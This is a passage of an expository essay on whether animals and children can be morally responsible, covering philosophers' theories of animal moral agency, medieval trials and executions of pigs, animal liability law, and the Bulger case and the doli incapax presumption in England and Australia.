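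Mormon crickets are a problem for this definition. They march in swarms, eating as they go, and they eat crickets that do not march. The swarm maintains a regular behaviour by severely harming those that depart from it, which seems to be all the definition requires. Westra and colleagues accept that the crickets therefore have a norm of marching, although this sounds absurd. They argue that some norms emerge from very simple dispositions, while others, such as the norms of human language, rest on a much richer psychology. A biologist can therefore establish that a community has a norm without knowing what its members think.

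This reply is coherent, and it suits field research because rewards and sanctions are easier to observe than thoughts. But norms defined this way are much less relevant to blame. A cricket that stops marching, for example, does nothing wrong. Even if Duane's community had a norm against killing females, he might not have understood it. And if the community had rewarded males for bullying females, bullying would have been the norm, but it would have been no more acceptable.

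Kristin Andrews requires somewhat more than Westra and colleagues do. On her account, an animal with a basic sense of norms can recognise agents, distinguish its own group from outsiders, learn the group's traditions, and respond emotionally when others follow or violate them. She finds good evidence that many animals have the first three abilities, but it is less certain that they have the fourth. The emotional response is the most relevant to Duane, because an animal could know its group's habits well and feel nothing when someone breaks them.

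### Distress at another's distress

An animal might respond to what makes an act wrong without any idea of a rule. If hurting Lola was wrong because it made her suffer, Duane may only have needed to notice her suffering and care about it. Several experiments have therefore studied how animals respond when others suffer.

In a study by Sato and colleagues (2015), rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves were quicker to learn to open the door. When rats could choose between freeing the companion and getting food, they tended to free the companion first.

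Rhesus monkeys made a greater sacrifice in experiments that Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris reported in 1964. A monkey could operate a device that gave it food but also gave another monkey a painful shock. According to Simoneau-Gilbert, most of the monkeys refrained from using it, and one refused to eat for five days and another for twelve.

These results may reflect concern for others or an attempt by the animals to relieve their own distress. A monkey may refuse the food because it finds the other monkey's reaction more unpleasant than hunger, and a rat may open the door because the scene upsets it. Rats that had been in the water learned faster, which fits either explanation, since the experience could have taught them what their companion was feeling or just made the scene more upsetting. A better test would give the rat an easy way to leave, because a rat that only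 wanted relief could then leave instead of opening the door.

Some chimpanzee behaviour is harder to explain this way. After a fight, bystanders sometimes hug the loser, although they could avoid its distress by staying away. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo called Krom, who tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie took it down and placed it upright in front of her. De Waal thinks that Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it. Hugging a loser could also be a way of keeping an ally, but that explanation seems less natural for Jakie's help with the tyre.

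De Waal was nevertheless reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. He found little evidence that animals judge behaviour that does not affect them directly, and he thought moral emotions require this kind of detachment. Still, if chimpanzees can notice and respond to distress, Duane probably noticed Lola's, so his failure to stop looks more like indifference.

### Korsgaard on stepping back

Christine Korsgaard thinks that an animal would not be moral however much sympathy it felt. For her, the essence of morality is "the ability to form and act on judgments of what we ought to do" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

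Korsgaard's argument starts from a difference in how animals and people are aware of their motives. A frightened antelope runs because it is aware of a leopard as something to run from. A frightened woman can also be aware that she is afraid and that her fear inclines her to run. This gives her some distance from the fear, so she can ask whether it is a good reason to run. If she is looking after a child who cannot keep up, she may decide that it is not. Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks the woman should ask whether the principle she would be acting on could hold for everyone.

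Korsgaard calls this power normative self-government. She thinks that only a creature with this power can have obligations and so act rightly or wrongly. Some research suggests that monkeys and dolphins can monitor how certain they are, a simple way of keeping track of one's own mind. But noticing that it is unsure which lever to press requires much less of an animal than asking whether it ought to be angry.

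De Waal objected that Korsgaard's theory is like reaching the top of a tower and declaring the rest of the building irrelevant. But Korsgaard can accept that human morality grew out of the social instincts of apes, because her claim is about what morality is, and how it evolved does not settle that.

Another common objection is that people who jump into a river to save a stranger often do not stop to think, yet others rightly praise them. Korsgaard has a reasonable answer, because her condition requires only that an agent be able to ask whether to act, even if the agent doesn't always do so. The rescuer had this ability, which a chimpanzee lacks if Korsgaard is right.

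Simoneau-Gilbert raises a harder problem about children. She cites Marjorie Rhodes and Lisa Chalik (2013), who found that children aged three to nine tend to treat harming members of another group more like breaking a convention than like a universal moral wrong. Children that age do not seem to fully grasp that moral norms protect everybody. By Korsgaard's standard, then, a five-year-old who shows great concern for her classmates is not exercising moral agency at all.

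If Korsgaard lowered the standard to include the five-year-old, she would have to give up the idea that self-government is what makes someone moral. She could instead raise it so that only adults met it, but would have to explain when in adulthood a person qualifies. Simoneau-Gilbert concludes that moral agency has several components and develops by degrees.

The difficulty of finding the dividing line is not decisive, since boys differ from men even though nobody can say on which day a boy becomes a man. The case of the kind five-year-old is more troubling, because her concern for her classmates seems to have some moral importance before she can govern herself in Korsgaard's sense. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick suggests one reason why a Kantian might overlook this. Kantians need self-government to explain why moral obligations have authority over us, but it does not follow that a creature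 needs self-government to be moved by moral considerations.

### Rowlands's moral subject

Mark Rowlands uses the term "moral subject" for creatures that are motivated by moral considerations but do not govern themselves. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that an animal can act for a moral reason even if it cannot put that reason into words.

Rowlands begins with his dog Hugo, who likes to chase squirrels. Hugo may not have the concept of a squirrel, but he can believe something like "the chaseable thing is up there". If there is a squirrel in the tree, that belief is true. Rowlands calls this relation tracking. It allows people to explain Hugo's behavior in terms of squirrels without assuming that he thinks about them as people do.

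Emotions can also be misguided. Fear is misguided if nothing is dangerous, and distress at another's suffering would be misguided if the suffering were not bad. Rowlands calls an emotion morally laden if it is misguided unless some moral claim is true. For distress at suffering, the claim is "this creature's distress is bad". The animal does not have to think this. Rowlands says the animal acts for a moral reason if its emotion tracks the claim and moves it to help.

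One of his examples is a dog in Chile that wove through traffic on a busy highway and dragged an injured, unconscious dog to safety. To be a moral subject, the dog must have a reliable mechanism that makes it sensitive to what is good or bad about a situation, so a single lucky rescue would not be enough.

Korsgaard would object that an emotion cannot be a moral reason for an animal that cannot control it. Rowlands breaks the reasoning into steps. A creature that cannot scrutinise its motives cannot control them. If it cannot control them, it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist or embrace them. In that case, its motives cannot be moral.

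Rowlands disputes the claim that scrutinising a motive gives an agent control over it. Suppose that Duane's rage pushes him into attacking, and that we give him the ability to notice the rage and judge that he should not act on it. The judgement is another state of his mind, so we can ask whether he controls it or it just happens to him. If control always requires scrutiny, he must scrutinise the judgement, then scrutinise that scrutiny, and so on without end. If he can control the judgement without scrutinising it, scrutiny was not the source of his control. Rowlands calls the mistake "the miracle-of-the-meta".

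The regress argument shows that scrutiny cannot by itself explain control, but not that an animal without scrutiny has control. Korsgaard could add that reflection at least allows a person to ask whether to stop. But Rowlands does not need to show that animals have control, because he holds that a motive can be morally good or bad even if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Even if determinism meant that Hitler was not responsible for anything, it would be very odd to say that his motives had no moral character. Rowlands makes a similar point about the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993.

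Rowlands thinks that to be responsible, an agent must understand what it is doing, what the consequences are likely to be and how to evaluate them. He accepts that this understanding comes in degrees, but he thinks animals have so little of it that we would almost certainly call them non-agents if we had to choose one label or the other.

### Delon's dilemma

Delon doubts that Rowlands can separate moral subjects from moral agents. He considers an elephant called Grace, who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when her efforts failed. If Rowlands is right about tracking, Grace was responding to the matriarch's suffering, which is a moral reason to help her.

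On a quality-of-will theory such as Nomy Arpaly's, Huckleberry Finn shows good will because he acts out of concern for what matters morally, though he does not think of it as moral. If Grace has the same kind of concern, she seems responsible for what she did. By the same reasoning, an animal that ignores suffering it can recognise shows indifference and may be blameworthy.

So Rowlands has a dilemma. If he keeps the claim that animals act for moral reasons, he seems to have to accept that some of them are moral agents. He can insist that no animal is responsible, but only if he means less by "acting for a moral reason" than he appeared to.

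Arpaly herself denies that animals respond to moral reasons. She thinks a dog's mind cannot track things like respect for persons or even friendship, although the dog may occasionally come close. Rowlands cannot give this answer, because his case that animals can be moral subjects depends on their tracking moral considerations.

Some philosophers think that people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise even if they had no alternative. Delon points out that Rowlands cannot use this argument either to show that animals deserve praise but not blame, because he rejects control as a condition of moral evaluation. The argument would not clearly help Duane anyway, since chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses.

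Rowlands could also respond by rejecting quality-of-will theories, which Delon grants his own argument depends on. Rowlands could then treat chimpanzees as Wolf treats JoJo, whose motives are plainly bad but who cannot see that they are. This would be consistent, but he would have to defend a demanding standard for responsibility after rejecting one for moral motivation. Delon notes that Rowlands also seems to suspect the usual standard is too demanding even for humans.

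Delon considers whether animals might be slightly responsible and so deserve only mild praise or blame. He worries that people would struggle to apply this, since they often blame children and people with mental disabilities who should be exempt. He prefers to separate attributability from accountability, so that we might judge a dog brave or foolish without demanding that it answer to us.

Gary Watson thinks that even this goes too far, because moral judgements of character apply only to beings that can adopt ends and pursue them. Delon replies by pointing to evidence that chimpanzees, orcas and bottlenose dolphins intentionally hurt one another. He concludes that, if quality-of-will theories are right, animals can be fitting targets for judgements of character, but people should not hold them accountable.

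### Holding each other responsible

Other philosophers are more willing to accept that animals are responsible. Asia Ferrin argues that empathy is enough for an animal to act for moral reasons, and so to show good will. She thinks that animals are probably responsible to members of their own species, because some seem to feel resentment, gratitude and forgiveness towards one another. People cannot communicate well enough with animals, or share enough of their social life, to hold them responsible.

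Dorna Behdadi defines a moral agent as a participant in practices of holding others responsible, rather than by what it can do alone. She compares the signals that dogs and their relatives exchange during play to asking for an explanation, giving an excuse and acknowledging a transgression. The comparison is suggestive, but a signal might restart a game without either dog thinking the other had done wrong.

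Simoneau-Gilbert tries to show how an animal could see another as having done wrong. She begins with emotional contagion, the tendency to catch another's feelings. An animal that suffers because its companion is suffering has access to how bad that suffering is, even if it has no concept of badness. Many animals can also recognise when someone causes suffering on purpose. She argues that these two abilities together give them access to what makes causing suffering wrong.

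Social animals also form relationships in which they come to expect others not to hurt them on purpose. When a companion hurts them, they become angry, and Simoneau-Gilbert interprets this anger as a form of blame. Empathy also allows the companion to recognise the anger and change its behaviour.

The main difficulty is that expecting something to happen is different from expecting something of someone. A man who kicks a vending machine because it kept his money is angry, but he does not think the machine has treated him badly. Simoneau-Gilbert considers and rejects the objection that animals' anger is of this kind, but it is hard to rule out for particular animals.

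In an experiment that illustrates the problem, Sarah Brosnan and de Waal (2003) gave capuchin monkeys a piece of cucumber while a partner received a grape. The monkeys became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have been protesting at unfair treatment, or they may only have expected something better from the experimenter, whatever the partner got. For Simoneau-Gilbert's purposes, it would help to know whether animals are angrier at deliberate harm than at equally painful and equally unexpected accidents. If they only expect not to be hurt, both should make them equally angry.

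Simoneau-Gilbert also explains how responsibility could be partial. A being with limited moral understanding can be responsible for a smaller range of acts, rather than slightly responsible for everything it does. She borrows an example from Paul Shapiro, who thinks it is appropriate to hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister but not for drawing attention to a disabled stranger in the street. The boy knows that hitting hurts, but he cannot be expected to understand how pointing at a stranger could hurt them.

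### What the views imply about Duane

Korsgaard would say that Duane did nothing wrong, however terrible the result was for Lola. He could be angry with her, but he could not ask himself whether his anger was a reason to hurt her, so he had no obligation to answer that question correctly.

Rowlands can say that Duane's motives were bad while denying that Duane was to blame. This case is less straightforward for Rowlands than the highway rescue, because the rescuing dog's distress tracked something true about the other dog. If Duane's rage tracked anything, it was the false idea that Lola deserved to be attacked. In Rowlands's terms, Duane's rage was misguided.

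A quality-of-will theorist would mainly ask whether Duane noticed that Lola was suffering. If he noticed and carried on, he showed indifference to her or something worse. His rage would not excuse him any more than it would excuse a man. Delon would let us count the attack against Duane's character, but not demand that he answer for it.

Ferrin would probably say that Duane was responsible to the other chimpanzees, though not to us. On Behdadi's account, his responsibility would depend partly on how the group normally dealt with violence and whether he took part in those practices. If the others threatened or avoided aggressors, he would look more like someone who could be held to account if he responded to such treatment by trying to make peace than if he treated their anger only as a danger to himself.

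On Simoneau-Gilbert's account, Duane could be responsible for beating Lola, because he may have been able to recognise that he was hurting her on purpose. He would not be responsible for her death if he did not understand that the fall could kill her.

Duane can be blamed only if he grasped something of what made the attack wrong and could have stopped for that reason. The monkeys that went hungry come closest to showing that a primate can do this, but they may only have been avoiding an unpleasant experience. The evidence about Duane is weaker still. It would be stronger if someone had seen him break off an earlier attack because his victim was in pain, when she could not fight back and no other chimpanzee was near enough to intervene. Without such an observation, one can reasonably argue that his motives were bad, but not that he was to blame.

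## A pig tried for killing a child

Nobody tried Duane for killing Lola, but for several centuries courts in western Europe prosecuted animals that had killed people. Historians have collected more than 200 legal actions against animals, and more than half of those in France involved pigs. According to Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution*, people fed pigs on scraps and waste, and a free-roaming pig could easily overpower a small child.

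### The sow of Falaise

On 9 January 1386 the hangman of Falaise, in Normandy, acknowledged receiving ten sous and ten deniers for dragging a sow to the place of execution and hanging her. The sow, about three years old, had eaten the face of a three-month-old baby in its cradle, and the baby had died. The hangman received another ten sous for a new glove. According to Executed Today's *The Sow of Falaise* (2013), his receipt is the only primary source for the case.

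Later writers added many details. E. P. Evans, whose 1906 book introduced English readers to animal trials, wrote that the sow was executed in man's clothes. Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Homicidal Hogs* quotes the passage, in which Evans calls the execution a strict application of "an eye for an eye". In other versions, which Discover Wildlife repeats, the executioner first mutilated the sow's snout and one foreleg to match the child's wounds, and a fresco in a local church commemorated the event. Nobody can check the fresco because it was whitewashed over. Some writers also claimed that other pigs were made to attend the hanging as a warning. The historian Paul Friedland found no basis for these additions. He thinks later authors could not understand the execution and altered the story until it looked like an attempt at deterrence.

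The receipt does not even establish that there was a trial. A court probably ordered the hanging, since an official paid a professional to do it, but historians have sometimes inferred a trial from much weaker evidence. In *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, Frank examines a case from Fontenay, near Paris, that many historians cite as the earliest. In about 1266, an abbey's steward burned a pig "en la Cour" after it had eaten a child. Frank argues that the phrase refers to an open yard, not a court of law. The steward may only have wanted to get rid of a dangerous animal and keep people from eating its meat, which they would have thought impure.

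### The sow of Savigny

The trial at Savigny, in Burgundy, is much better documented, although historians now have only a transcript that Jacques Berriat-Saint-Prix published in 1829. Shortly before Christmas 1456, a sow killed a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. People caught her and her six piglets with blood on them, and officials locked up all seven. On 10 January 1457, the pigs came before a judge, Nicolas Quarroillon. A prosecutor acted for the lady of Savigny, and the clerk named nine witnesses.

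The pigs' owner, Jehan Bailly, was formally the defendant, and the clerk wrote that the boy had died through Bailly's fault. But Bailly never went to prison, and the prosecutor did not ask for his death. The judge asked him three times whether he wanted to say anything against the sow's execution, and he declined. After taking advice on Burgundian custom, the judge sentenced the sow to hang by her hind feet for "murder and homicide". A hangman from Chalon-sur-Saône took her by cart to an oak tree and hanged her there.

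Nobody could show that the piglets had eaten any part of the boy. The judge offered to return them to Bailly if he promised to bring them back should such evidence appear. Bailly refused, so the court gave them to the lady of Savigny as ownerless goods. The transcript gives only the lack of proof as grounds for the court's treatment of the piglets. In *The Book of Days* (1864), quoted in Futility Closet's *Bacon Testimony* (2009), Robert Chambers adds their youth and their mother's bad example, which would have implied something about the minds of pigs. The transcript also contains no record of torture or a confession, though some historians have claimed that the sow confessed under torture.

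### Whether the courts thought pigs were guilty

The word "murder" normally implied a state of mind. *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France* (MacGregor, 2019) examines receipts for animal executions, mainly from Burgundy. Many clerks wrote only that a pig had "killed" a child, but others wrote that it had "murdered" one. A fourteenth-century compilation of French customs defined murder as a deliberate or premeditated killing, and homicide as a killing in the heat of the moment.

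Officials also followed much the same procedure for pigs as for people. In 1349, a pig at Pont-de-l'Arche spent 146 days in prison at two deniers a day, the same rate as for a man suspected of stealing cloth. At Rouvre in 1404, carpenters built a gallows for three pigs. The town of Duesme brought in a hangman from nearly 80 kilometres away.

This evidence shows that officials treated the killings as crimes, but not that they looked for what lawyers now call mens rea, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. In the Savigny transcript, nobody asks what the sow intended or whether she knew that killing a child was wrong. The judge convicted her of both murder and homicide. Those words usually referred to killings committed in different states of mind, so the phrase looks more like a legal formula than a finding about her. His doubts about the piglets concerned only what they had eaten.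 MacGregor says that the receipts do not show why the executions took place.

Some people at the time thought the practice made no sense. The jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote in 1283 that animals cannot be responsible for what they do, because they do not know good from evil and have no malicious intent. Regan took a similar view of the wolf seven centuries later.

Burgundian custom is also hard to explain as a judgement of guilt. If an ox or a horse killed someone, the lord was supposed to confiscate and sell it, while other animals were to be hanged by their hind feet. An ox is no less guilty than a pig, but it was presumably worth more alive. Courts did not always follow this distinction, and a horse was executed in Dijon in 1389. The same rule prescribed hanging by the feet for Jews who killed, which suggests that it served to degrade its victims.

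The sow of Savigny clearly acted, and she knew that she was eating something. There is no evidence that she could understand that killing the boy was wrong, or hold back for that reason. Necessity is a weaker defence for her than for a hungry lion because people kept her, though nobody recorded how well Bailly fed her. The villagers' norm against killing children applied to Bailly, who should have controlled the sow. It probably applied to the sow only in the sense that people would kill her if she broke it. She also could not answer for the killing, and the judge asked Bailly whether there was any reason the execution should not go ahead.

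### Why anyone would try a pig

Legal actions against animals were most frequent between 1500 and 1700, so they were not a relic of the early Middle Ages. Evans attributed the trials to a childish urge to punish irrational creatures, which he thought typical of primitive peoples. That urge has not disappeared. Goodwin and Benforado (2014), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, asked people about animals that had attacked humans. They chose animals because killing one does not deter others, so deterrence could not explain the answers. Participants were more inclined to think the animal deserved to die if the loss of its victim seemed greater. They also thought the culprit deserved to die more than an almost identical animal of the same species that had done nothing.

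An animal that has attacked once may be more dangerous than one that has not. That might explain part of the second result, but not why the victim's identity matters. Villagers in Savigny could therefore have felt strongly that the sow deserved to die without having any theory about what pigs understand.

Other historians think the trials helped communities recover. When a pig eats a child, the death is horrifying and senseless, and a trial gave people a familiar way to call it wrong and do something about it. MacGregor suggests that the law made such animals less alien, because people could treat a killer pig as a member of the community that had done wrong instead of as something wild and uncontrollable. This seems plausible but is hard to test, because one could say that almost any public ceremony restores order.

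The trials may also have been a message to people that owners should watch their pigs, parents should watch their children, and the local lord had the power to execute. The best evidence for this comes from Bondy, near Paris, where a horse killed a man in 1317 and its owner hid it from the judges. The owner had to pay a fine and the value of the horse, and the judges then had a figure of it dragged to the gallows and hanged. Hanging a figure could not protect anybody or give the horse what it deserved, so the judges were presumably addressing the onlookers.

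The economist Peter Leeson offers a different explanation in *Vermin Trials* (2013), but it covers only church trials of pests. Secular courts prosecuted individual domestic animals for killing or injuring people, while church courts dealt with insects, rodents and other pests that ruined crops. Since nobody could catch and execute them all, the church courts ordered the pests to leave and cursed them if they stayed. One court cursed snails near Autun in 1487. Leeson argues that the Church used these trials to protect its income from tithes, the share of the harvest that people owed it. People who doubted that excommunication did any harm had little reason to pay. If the pests left after a trial, the Church's curses looked effective and people became more willing to pay.

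Leeson's account explains why a court would try animals that could not hear it. One difficulty is that theologians and jurists often opposed these trials, and popular pressure seems to have kept the church trials going. Thomas Aquinas had already condemned cursing irrational creatures. Even if the account holds for vermin, it does not apply to the sow of Savigny, which a lord's court sentenced to a physical punishment. Executing pigs also cost money. Hanging one at Mantes in 1403 cost nearly 70 sous, most of it for a hangman who came from Paris. The explanation about careless owners fits pigs but not snails, which belonged to nobody.

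### What the law did instead

English law usually treated an animal that had killed someone as property. The Crown could claim any animal or object that had caused a death, or its value, as a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury decided which animal or object had caused the death and set its value. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a stationary cart, only the wheel was forfeit, but if the moving cart ran him over, the cart and its load were forfeit too. The rule covered wheels as well as horses, so it cannot have depended on guilt. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, after juries had begun to impose large ones on railway engines. That year it also gave the families of people killed through someone else's fault a right to claim compensation.

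Other rules depend on what the owner knew. The Book of Exodus requires people to stone an ox that gores someone to death, but it punishes the owner only if he had been warned that the ox gored and had failed to keep it in. Under traditional common law, an owner who knows that his dog tends to bite, for example because it has bitten someone before, must pay for the injuries it causes, even if he took care to prevent them. If he had no reason to suspect the dog, the victim generally has to prove that the owner was careless.

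The keeper's knowledge does not matter if the animal belongs to a dangerous species. The keeper of a tiger or an elephant is strictly liable, which means they must pay for harm it causes even without proof of fault. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which went after it and knocked over a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow but still ordered the circus to pay. Strict liability gives keepers a reason to be careful and compensates victims without anyone having to investigate the animal's motives. This is one reason some lawyers want similar rules for AI systems.

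Courts still order the deaths of individual animals. In England and Wales, under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a court that convicts someone of letting a dog get dangerously out of control can order its destruction. The court considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and it can spare a dog that would not endanger the public, for example if the owner keeps it muzzled. Executed Today notes that Friedland connects such decisions with the medieval executions. They are similar in that a judge hears evidence about what an animal did and decides whether it should live. But under the Act the accused is the owner, and the decision about the dog depends on future danger, as it did with the bear JJ4.

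### Punishment without understanding

People usually justify punishment by what the offender deserves, by deterrence, by the need to protect others, or by what it expresses about the offence. The hanging at Savigny served some of these aims, although the sow could not understand the reason for it.

Killing the pig certainly protected people from her, and protection does not require an offender to understand anything. But a butcher could have killed her without a trial.

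Deterrence is less straightforward. An animal can learn to avoid something if pain follows immediately, but the sow was locked up for about three weeks and then died, so she had no chance to learn. Other pigs could not learn from her death, although their owners could learn from Bailly, who lost seven animals through his carelessness. But if the purpose was to warn owners, the court was really punishing Bailly, and a fine would have worked as well.

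The hanging could also express the community's view that the boy's death mattered. That message was addressed to people, so the sow did not have to understand it. But some philosophers, such as Antony Duff, think that punishment should communicate blame to the offender and invite repentance, and no court could do that with a pig. Another objection is that the sow was a moral patient, and hanging by the feet is a slow and painful way to die. The judges at Bondy used a model instead to make their point.

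Whether an offender deserves punishment depends mainly on what she understood and could control at the time of the offence, rather than on whether she can later understand the punishment. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the United States Supreme Court prohibited the execution of insane prisoners, even those who were sane when they killed. One can believe that such a prisoner deserves to die and still think it pointless or cruel to execute him while he cannot understand why. The sow could not understand her punishment, and there is no good reason to think she deserved it either.

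An animal with more moral understanding would raise a harder problem, which is the subject of Shupe's *Punishing Moral Animals* (2021). Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they have done, whether or not punishing them does any good. Shupe argues that if retributivists are right and some animals are moral agents, then some animals will sometimes deserve punishment. Shupe also explores the idea that humans are best placed to inflict it. By this reasoning, if orcas had moral competence and tormented a seal for amusement, they would deserve to suffer, and perhaps people should punish them.

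Most people would find this absurd. Many would conclude that orcas cannot be moral agents, but the absurdity may instead count against retribution. If it seems wrong to make an orca suffer when nobody benefits, perhaps it is also wrong to do this to a human. A retributivist could reply that the orcas deserve punishment but that humans have no business inflicting it, much as Borchert and Dewey say about blaming lions. That reply is consistent, but it means the orcas deserve a punishment that nobody may carry out. A dislike of punishing animals is therefore poor evidence that no animal is a moral agent, though none of this shows that any animal is one.

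Martha Nussbaum, in *Justice for Animals* (2022), argues more modestly that people can hold trained dogs partly accountable. Unlike Bailly's sow, a trained dog has been taught not to bite, can usually stop itself, and pays close attention to how people react to it. But it may understand only that biting gets it into trouble, not that biting is wrong. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) found that the guilty look many owners think they see after a dog misbehaves depended on whether the owner scolded the dog, not on whether it had disobeyed.

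Horowitz's result removes the evidence owners most often cite that dogs have a sense of having done wrong, but it does not show that they lack one. Partial accountability could still make sense if it covers only rules a dog has learned and could have followed, and if the only penalty is an immediate scolding. A destruction order several months later would mean nothing to the dog. Training can also shift the blame to a human. If a guard dog bites a visitor on command, the handler who taught it to do so should answer for the bite.

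## Two human cases: a child who kills and a psychopathic offender

For centuries, English common law presumed that a child under 14 was doli incapax, Latin for "incapable of crime". The child could not be guilty of an offence unless the prosecution proved that he knew his act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. The judge at Savigny did not ask whether the sow knew that killing a boy was wrong. Doli incapax is the most explicit test of moral understanding in criminal law. Courts normally take such understanding for granted in adults, even in psychopaths, who can say what is wrong but may not care.

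### The killing of James Bulger

On 12 February 1993, two ten-year-old boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, skipped school and led two-year-old James Bulger away from a shopping centre near Liverpool. They took him more than two miles, beat him to death and left him on a railway line for a train to run over.

No child under ten could commit a crime in England, and the presumption of incapacity protected those aged ten to thirteen. The House of Lords (2009) later traced the history of this presumption. Early writers asked whether a child could "discern between good and evil". In 1918 a judge told a jury that it could convict a boy only if he had known that his act was "gravely wrong, seriously wrong".

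Thompson and Venables stood trial for murder in November 1993, before a judge and jury at Preston Crown Court. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of V. v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the prosecution called a psychiatrist, Susan Bailey, to help rebut the presumption. She had seen Venables several times and thought he was of average intelligence and would have understood that abducting a small child, hurting him and abandoning him on the tracks was wrong. The boys' headmistress said that children know from the age of four or five that it is wrong to hit another child with a weapon. The judge told the jurors that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the boys knew their actions were wrong. The jury convicted both boys.

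The headmistress's evidence was weaker than it sounds. The presumption was meant to make the court consider the particular child, and it would protect almost no ten-year-old accused of violence if evidence of what five-year-olds generally know were enough to rebut it. Bailey's evidence was better because it concerned Venables himself. A ten-year-old is also unlikely to think that beating a toddler to death is merely naughty, though he might honestly think that about riding a train without a ticket.

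The boys clearly acted, and they knew they were hurting a small child. It is harder to say whether they could have held back because it was wrong. They had opportunities to stop, since several people saw them with James along the way and the boys could have handed him to any of these people. But having the chance to stop is different from being able to stop for a moral reason. The presumption concerned only what a child knew, so the prosecution did not have to show that this knowledge could have affected what he did.

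The norm against killing applied to both boys, and nothing forced them to break it. The judge nevertheless recommended that they serve only eight years for retribution and deterrence, and said he would have recommended eighteen for adults. He mentioned their age and their homes, where they had seen or suffered abuse, drunkenness and violence. The difference suggests he thought they were less to blame than adults would have been, although the jury could only find them guilty or not guilty.

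Venables was in no condition to answer for the killing at his trial. He cried inconsolably when Bailey saw him and could not talk usefully about what had happened. He later said that he had spent much of the trial counting in his head and making shapes with his shoes. The European Court of Human Rights ruled the trial unfair. But a child who cannot follow a three-week trial may still have understood, nine months earlier, that he was doing something terrible. Another psychiatrist, who interviewed Venables for the defence, found extreme distress, guilt and fear of punishment. Guilt is better evidence of moral understanding than fear, though he may have felt it only after the killing.

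### The test in England and Australia since then

The presumption had critics long before 1993. In the 1950s the lawyer Glanville Williams complained that it gave the most protection to the children with the most warped moral standards, who might need correction most. Parliament abolished the presumption from 30 September 1998. Some lawyers thought a child could still try to prove that he had not known his act was wrong, but the House of Lords decided in 2009 that this defence had also been abolished. A ten-year-old in England can therefore be guilty of a crime without understanding that it was seriously wrong, if he had any intention or knowledge the offence requires.

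Adam Price, a member of the Welsh Parliament, said this left "the worst of both worlds", a low age of responsibility without the old protection (Haines, 2026, *Too young to vote, old enough for the dock*). The Bar Council, which represents barristers, wants to raise the age to 14. LBC's *Minimum age of criminal responsibility 'should be raised from ten to 14'* reports that campaigners blame the memory of the Bulger case for the reluctance to change it. The age in England and Wales is still ten, but ministers have announced plans to raise it, according to The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility*.

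Australian courts kept the presumption and made the test more exact. The High Court of Australia's *RP v The Queen* (2016) concerned a boy who had sexually assaulted his younger brother when he was about eleven and a half. The trial judge inferred that the boy knew this was seriously wrong, because he had used force on a distressed child, silenced him, stopped when an adult came home, and told his brother to say nothing. The High Court acquitted him. Apart from the circumstances of the offences, the prosecution had offered no evidence that this particular boy understood they were morally wrong, and later tests had put his intelligence in the borderline disabled range.

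The boy obviously knew that he had something to hide, so this decision will seem perverse to many people. But children also hide things that are merely naughty, and stopping when an adult arrives shows only that a child expects trouble. The brother's distress is more relevant because it gave the boy a moral reason to stop. He did not stop, however, so we cannot tell from his behaviour whether he recognised that reason and ignored it or failed to recognise it.

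The High Court of Australia also considered whose standards a child must know. A child might know that an act is illegal, that ordinary people think it wrong, or that it is wrong by his own, possibly eccentric, standards. The court chose the standards of ordinary people, as in the traditional test for insanity. This partly answers Williams, because a child with warped standards can still be guilty if he knows what other people think. But a child could pass the test without accepting any of those standards himself, so it requires less than Wolf's account of moral competence does.

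*Review of the operation of doli incapax in NSW* (Bellew and Loy, 2025) reports that, after the decision, the share of court cases against children aged ten to thirteen in New South Wales that ended in a proven offence fell from 76 per cent in 2015–16 to 16 per cent in 2022–23. Prosecutors withdrew all charges in 53 per cent of cases, up from 12 per cent. The earlier figures probably included many children whose understanding nobody had properly examined, since children's moral understanding presumably did not decline in seven years.

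Bellew and Loy recommended keeping the test and writing it into legislation, and the state's parliament did so in 2025. The Law Society of NSW's *Youth justice reforms* (2026) sets out the new provision, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The prosecution must prove the child knew that what he did was "seriously wrong in a moral sense". A court may not infer this from the act alone, but it may infer it from the act together with the surrounding circumstances, even if there is no other evidence about the child's moral development or that evidence points the other way. The statute's example is a child who plans the offence, including by equipping himself to avoid detection.

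According to the NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government passes reforms strengthening responses to youth crime*, the law makes it easier for prosecutors to rebut the presumption. That may be good policy, but planning to avoid detection is poor evidence of moral understanding. A ten-year-old who wears gloves to steal sweets knows about fingerprints but may not understand that stealing is wrong. If courts treat such precautions as enough to rebut the presumption, they will partly be testing whether a child knew he might get caught instead of whether he knew his act was wrong.

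Other Australian jurisdictions have different rules. In Queensland, the test is whether a child had the capacity to know that he should not do the act, a difference that Bar News' *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (2023) discusses. A child who could have realised that an act was wrong, but gave it no thought, might be guilty in Queensland but not in New South Wales. In the Australian Capital Territory, the minimum age of criminal responsibility has been 14 since July 2025, except for children of 12 or 13 who commit certain serious violent offences and know that their conduct is wrong.

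### Evil motives without responsibility

Mark Rowlands uses the Bulger case to support his category of moral subjects, which act for moral reasons without being responsible. He assumes that Thompson and Venables were too young to be responsible. But they told the police that they had planned to abduct and murder a child that day, and Rowlands thinks it would be absurd to deny that their motives were evil. If so, a being can have good or evil motives without being responsible for acting on them, and this might be true of animals.

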